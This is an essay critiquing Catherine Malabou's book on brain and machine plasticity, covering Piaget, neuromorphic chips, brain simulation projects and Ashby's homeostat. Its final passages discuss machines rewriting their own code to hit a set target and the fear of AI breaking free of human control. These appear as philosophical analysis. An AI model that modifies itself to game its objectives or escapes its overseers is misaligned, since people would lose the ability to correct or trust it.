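Piaget called child psychology "a kind of mental embryology" because he regarded mental development as part of the growth of the embryo, which in his view continues until adulthood. He pointed out that the body's growth also depends partly on its environment. In *Biology and Knowledge* (1967), he was more cautious and called mental development and embryonic growth "rather closely comparable". He thought both pose the same problem of how the genome and the environment work together.

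Two processes can involve the same problem and solve it differently. A child's mind does literally develop as part of a growing organism, but "assimilation" and "accommodation" don't name anything that cells do, and equilibration doesn't predict when a child will notice that her ideas conflict or which new idea she will reach. Changeux's theory describes a mechanism in a stronger sense, since its equations predict that only one nerve ending will remain. That mechanism eliminates surplus connections, while Piaget's children build operations they did not have before. Malabou says that Piaget's theory "resonates" with contemporary epigenetics, and she has shown little more than that.

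Malabou can't easily settle for a resemblance, because she wrote in *Before Tomorrow* that her whole argument would be meaningless if epigenesis were only an image. Ian James, in his introduction to *Plasticity*, defends her by arguing that the plasticity of the brain is not merely analogous to that of concepts, and that her idea lets us think about how one kind of form passes into the other. This describes her ambition fairly, but we still need an explanation of what happens in a child's brain when she realises that she could pour the beads back, and neither Piaget nor Malabou gives one.

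### The stages after Piaget

Piaget's general idea that children construct their understanding has held up better than his stages. Most developmental psychologists no longer believe that a child's thinking changes all at once, across every subject. Piaget's own results already looked uneven, since children could infer at seven or eight that A and C are the same length if both equal B, but could not make the same inference about weight until nine or ten.

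Later experimenters also found that his tasks could hide what children knew. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed two equal rows of counters to children aged four to six. When an adult spread out one row, few children said the numbers were still the same, but most did when a "naughty teddy" disturbed the row. Perhaps children assume that an adult who changes something and then repeats a question wants a new answer. However, the teddy may have made children seem to understand more than they did, because other researchers found that some still said "the same" after it had taken a counter away.

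The decline of Piaget's stage theory does limited damage to Malabou's argument because, although she describes the stages as universal steps, her argument rests on equilibration. Burman (2016), in *Constructive History*, also examines the claim that Piaget's last works contain a "new theory" beyond the standard stage theory.

Research on babies is more of a threat to Piaget's account. He thought that infants begin to search for hidden objects only in the second half of their first year. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues reported that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box should have been, as if they expected the box to still be there. Psychologists dispute what this means, but some, including Elizabeth Spelke, conclude that humans are born with a core of knowledge about objects and numbers. If they are right, children construct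 less than Piaget believed. Malabou's account leaves room for this, since intelligence can still form itself from a starting point it did not make. She says that innateness does not disappear entirely and that the laws by which schemata form are "preordained".

In *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, the French sociologist Tristan Fournier (2018) counts Malabou's use of Bourdieu and Piaget among the book's great strengths, because it shows that social scientists could anticipate the plasticity of intelligence well before epigenetics developed. The praise suits Piaget better than Bourdieu, who came after Changeux. Fournier's more telling criticism is that Malabou sees epigenetics as a chance for people to invent themselves, although it also has a deterministic side, especially in medicine. If a mother's diet in pregnancy changes how her child's genes work, the environment has shaped the child,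 but the child had no more choice in this than in its DNA.

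## Programmable plasticity and the step to automatic intelligence

Malabou says she could have ended her second stage with Piaget. If experience helps to shape the brain and intelligence forms itself, philosophers no longer need to protect thought from biology. But recent work on artificial intelligence, she writes, "shook me out of my nondogmatic slumber". An article about a computer chip persuaded her that her 2004 argument against comparing brains with computers was wrong.

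### The chip that changed her mind

The chip was TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in August 2014. It has 4,096 small cores, with about a million artificial neurons and 256 million artificial synapses in total. Most computers spend a lot of time and energy moving data between memory and a separate processor, whereas each TrueNorth core keeps its memory next to the circuits that use it. The neurons send one another brief pulses called *spikes*, and a core does little until a spike arrives. Modha (2014), who led the project, reports in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that the chip uses 70 milliwatts. A brain uses about 20 watts.

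The article's headline said that the chip mimics the human brain. Malabou thinks this is too weak, because the chip does not imitate a synaptic connection: "It is a synapse." She expects the computers of tomorrow to adapt and modify themselves, which would mean that engineers can program plasticity. She argues that this would still be plasticity, because the brain's own plasticity also has a programme behind it. Genes set up the mechanisms through which experience acts, so biological plasticity is "programmed not to be programmed". She concludes that plasticity cannot be what separates brains from machines, and that the contrast she drew in 2004 between living plasticity and the mere flexibility of technology did not exist.

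TrueNorth is a bad example for this argument, because its synapses do not change with use, which is the one property for which Malabou values synapses. She should have noticed this, since she quotes Modha saying that his team envisions "augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity" in a later generation of computers. In the same post, he also wrote, "we have not built the brain, or any brain here". *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) gives TrueNorth as an example of off-chip learning, in which engineers train a network on ordinary digital hardware and then copy the finished *weights*, the strengths of its connections, onto the chip.

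IBM had built a learning chip earlier, as one of two prototypes it made in 2011 with 256 neurons each. According to Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*, the learning chip had 65,536 synapses that could learn, and the other had 262,144 programmable synapses.

### Chips that learn

Other chips have the plasticity that TrueNorth lacked. Intel's Loihi and its successor Loihi 2 can use *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a rule that neuroscientists first found in living tissue. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Loihi 2 applies the rule with circuits right beside the memory that holds the weights. Its rules can also include a further signal, such as an error or a reward, that affects how much a synapse changes. The SpiNNaker chips, which began at the University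 of Manchester, run their learning rules as software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because researchers can try many different rules on the same hardware.

Some of these machines are now very large. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons across 1,152 Loihi 2 processors, and China's Darwin Monkey, with more than two billion.

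Learning on neuromorphic chips is still limited. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a network that stores typical examples, called prototypes, and adjusts them as new data arrive. The full version ran only in simulation. On the chip, software limits meant the network could not revise a prototype after writing it. *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds that most on-chip methods suit training a network for a task and have not been developed for adapting a trained network while it is in use. Adapting during use is closer to how a brain learns.

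Malabou's conclusion still holds even though her example fails, because a plastic machine doesn't need a special chip. A neural network running as software on an ordinary computer changes the strengths of its connections as it learns. Dennett had made much the same point about memory, in the passage Malabou liked but set aside in 2004. Engineers already had neural networks of this kind in the 1980s, so her old thesis was wrong when she published it.

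The idea of being "programmed not to be programmed" is the best part of the argument. In Changeux's theory, genes set up the selection of synapses, and activity helps decide which ones stay. In a neural network, engineers provide the connections and a learning rule, and the data help decide the weights. Neither programme specifies the result in advance. The network's plasticity is also real rather than simulated, because Malabou defines plasticity by what a thing can do, and the network's connections really change with experience. The two programmes differ in how much they leave open. Brains grow and remove physical connections, while a chip's circuits are fixed when it is made. Engineers also choose a learning rule for a purpose, which evolution did not do.

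### Blue Brain and the human brain that never arrived

Malabou's other evidence is the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005. His team began with the neocortical column, a tiny cylinder of tissue that they treated as the basic unit of the cortex. A rat's column has about 10,000 neurons. By her account, the team simulated one column in 2008 and a hundred of them, a million cells in all, in 2011. They planned to finish simulating a human brain, equal to a thousand rat brains, in 2023, and Markram hoped to make it conscious.

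The European Union put Markram's idea at the centre of its ten-year Human Brain Project in 2013. Within a year, nearly eight hundred neuroscientists had signed an open letter attacking the project's cost, centralised management and neglect of thought and behaviour. The project changed its leadership and put more effort into shared data and software for brain research. Malabou expected a simulated human brain in 2023, but the project ended that September without producing one. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models. Siddiqi remarks in *The Ever Changing Nature of Human Intelligence* that Malabou did not foresee this failure. Malabou reported the open letter, but in her next chapter she wrote of "the total simulation of the human brain" as though it were our present situation.

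Brain simulation has advanced a good deal since then, though on smaller brains. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) runs the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, on Intel's chips. Late in 2025 a team led from the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has thousands of times as many neurons. Another difficulty for Malabou, besides size, is that a wiring diagram records an animal's brain at one moment, and researchers can't tell from it alone how the connections would change if the animal went on learning.

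### Are today's AI systems plastic?

Leading AI systems learn on conventional processors, and synaptic chips have played almost no part in their success. We cannot infer from these systems' ability whether they are plastic in Malabou's sense, because a person who could never form another memory might still play brilliant chess.

These systems receive form during training, when their weights start out random and come to store what the systems learn. Once a company releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed until the next round of training. The model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, and many systems keep notes for later, but neither changes the network. If the notes count as part of the system, it is a little plastic even in use. Counting them seems reasonable, because people also change what they can do by writing things down, but keeping notes is far from the rewiring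 that Malabou admired in brains.

If engineers keep training a network while people use it, new learning tends to overwrite old learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues described a less obvious problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). When they gave standard networks one task after another, the networks gradually became worse at learning anything new, until they did no better than much shallower ones. Their remedy was to keep resetting a small share of the least-used units at random. This is close to Malabou's explosive sense of plasticity, because the network has to lose some of its form to go on learning.

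Giving form to oneself is the hardest part of Malabou's definition to satisfy. She borrows a test for it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted machines that could access and change their own source code. Such machines, she says, would "become their own authors". This is a much better test than counting artificial neurons. But a system could pass it and still rewrite itself only to score higher on a target its makers had set, a kind of adaptation that Malabou used to call flexibility.

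### Bourdieu's objection and the two meanings of automatism

Malabou opens her third chapter by imagining Bourdieu scolding her for naively thinking that plasticity leads straight to freedom. Societies get their order into people's bodies through the brain's capacity to learn, so states, companies and computer systems can all capture that capacity. Advertisers, for example, want brains that adapt to any content. Malabou cites the head of the French television group TF1, who in 2004, the year of her earlier book, described the advertising slots he sold as free time in human brains.

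The objection is strong, and it damages Malabou's earlier view more than any chip does. The same ability to learn that lets a person form a new habit also lets a broadcaster form it for her. Malabou accepts this and stops looking for a natural part of the mind untouched by mechanism. She now says that intelligence is "always already artificial". If she is right, any resistance to automatism has to come from within it.

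Malabou draws on two meanings of "automatic". An automatism can be an involuntary movement, such as a knee jerking when a doctor taps it. But the Greek *automatos* means "that which moves by itself", which describes a toddler who crosses the room because she wants to. Philosophers who despised intelligence for being automatic were thinking of involuntary movement. Malabou wants to show that the two meanings belong together, and that something can run by itself and also break its own routine.

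Malabou takes her human case from Dewey. In his view, habits began as answers to problems, and they work until the situation changes. Suppose a baker has made the same bread for years, and one winter the dough stops rising. She notices that something is wrong, works out that the kitchen is too cold, thinks of letting the dough stand longer, reasons about what that would do to the yeast, and then tries it. These are roughly Dewey's five steps of *inquiry*. The baker still relies on habit, because she solves the problem with what years of baking have taught her. For Dewey, intelligence can itself become a habit of solving problems, which works by revising other habits.

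This is a good answer to the old charge that habits must be stupid, but it doesn't quite show that intelligence is automatic. Malabou argues that our ability to stand back from ourselves is automatic because it is rooted in the nervous system. But using an automatic ability can still take effort. The baker did not choose to have a brain that can question a recipe, yet she might easily have blamed the flour and carried on. Dewey's account also doesn't fully answer Bourdieu, since the people who sell other people's attention are good at solving problems too.

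### Ashby's machine

Malabou's account of plasticity in machines relies on the historian David Bates, whom she credits with her "conversion". Bates argues that some founders of computing took an interest in the brain because it is plastic. They were struck by how patients recover after brain injuries, and wondered whether a machine could reorganise itself in the same way. One of them, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, reasoned that a break changes a machine's organisation, which gives it "fresh chances of moving to a new equilibrium", or of breaking again.

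In 1948 Ashby built such a machine, the *homeostat*. It had four linked units, each with a magnet that moved a needle, and each unit's current affected the other three. When a needle swung too far from the middle, a switch in its unit jumped to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, changing how that unit responded to the others. If the new arrangement was also unstable, the switch jumped again. Ashby could reverse one of the connections so that the machine's old balance became impossible, and after its needles had swung about for a while it would settle into a new one.

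The homeostat shows how an automatism can interrupt itself. Nobody tells the machine which arrangement to adopt, and every part of it belongs to the mechanism. Malabou finds a parallel in the film *Ex Machina*, where a character describes Jackson Pollock's drip painting as neither deliberate nor random. She also sees a resemblance between the homeostat and Piaget's account of how children lose and rebuild their mental equilibrium.

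The resemblance has limits. Piaget's children keep what they have learned, while the homeostat searches blindly and generally has to search again if an old disturbance returns. Ashby also decided how far a needle could swing before it counted as a failure. Malabou goes too far when she says that fallibility "alone" makes a machine intelligent, because most machines break down without showing any intelligence. She quotes Alan Turing's remark that intelligence departs from the disciplined behaviour of computation. Turing called the departure "a rather slight one", and Erkan quotes more of the sentence, in which Turing rules out departures that lead to "random behavior, or to pointless repetitive loops".

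Canguilhem had denied that machines could do any of this. He observed that a child who loses half her brain can recover many abilities, whereas a mechanism cannot repair itself. The homeostat is a small counterexample, but TrueNorth is not. Malabou emphasises that TrueNorth keeps working when some of its cores fail, but this shows spare capacity rather than reorganisation. Patel and colleagues still list recovery from damage as a difference between brains, which can partly rewire themselves, and artificial networks, which mostly depend on redundancy.

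In her third metamorphosis, Malabou imagines brains and machines causing breakdowns in each other, so that both have to reorganise. She gives no real example, but Go provides a partial one, in which a machine led people to reorganise. After the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, professionals improved their play by giving up some openings they had trusted for generations and adopting some of the program's moves.

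### Structural identity or a difference in nature?

Malabou concludes in her third chapter that plasticity is where brains and machines meet, and that it seals their "structural identity". She seems to take this back in the postscript to the English edition, where she says that the artificial brain now differs from the human one by "a difference in nature", and that the two become more incommensurable as machines get better at imitating the biological.

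Her reason is the speed and processing power of algorithms. That is a difference of degree, and she needs a further argument to show a difference in nature. She also says that algorithms improvise and imitate styles, but people do too, so this hardly makes machines different in kind.

"Structural identity" is no better supported. Patel and colleagues report that it took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to model the behaviour of a single human neuron. Malabou would do better to claim only that brains and some machines share a capacity, as birds and aeroplanes both fly though they are built very differently. Read this way, her two statements are compatible, and the first is enough to refute her 2004 thesis.

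Reviewers have been kinder about the change of mind. Erkan calls it a "profound admission" and connects it with the media theorist Alexander Galloway's remark that the only true plasticity is one that changes into its opposite. Describing a retraction this way would make plasticity impossible to refute, since any mistake about it would become another example of it. Erkan also accepts that synaptic chips have a plastic intelligence of their own without asking whether TrueNorth could learn. In *Catherine Malabou. Morphing Intelligence* (2020), a review for *Critical Inquiry*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles praises the precision of the prose and finds the conclusions "realistic yet hopeful". The conclusions are hopeful, but "realistic" is a generous description of a book that took Markram's timetable so seriously.

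In the postscript, Malabou also addresses the fear, which she says she had underestimated, that intelligent machines will make their own decisions and replace us. She calls AI the fourth blow to human self-love, after those that Freud attributed to Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis. She distinguishes two ways of losing control. In the first, machines break free of us, which she dismisses as a science-fiction story that helps powerful people keep their power. She wants us instead "to lose control of intelligence intelligently", which would mean that those people give up their private hold on AI and let citizens decide together how to use it.

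Malabou is right that people can profit from fear of a technology they are selling, but that doesn't show the fear is mistaken. Dismissing it is also hard to reconcile with her argument, made over two chapters, that machines will modify themselves, interrupt their own routines and become their own authors. If they can do this, it is reasonable to worry about what they will turn themselves into, whoever owns them.
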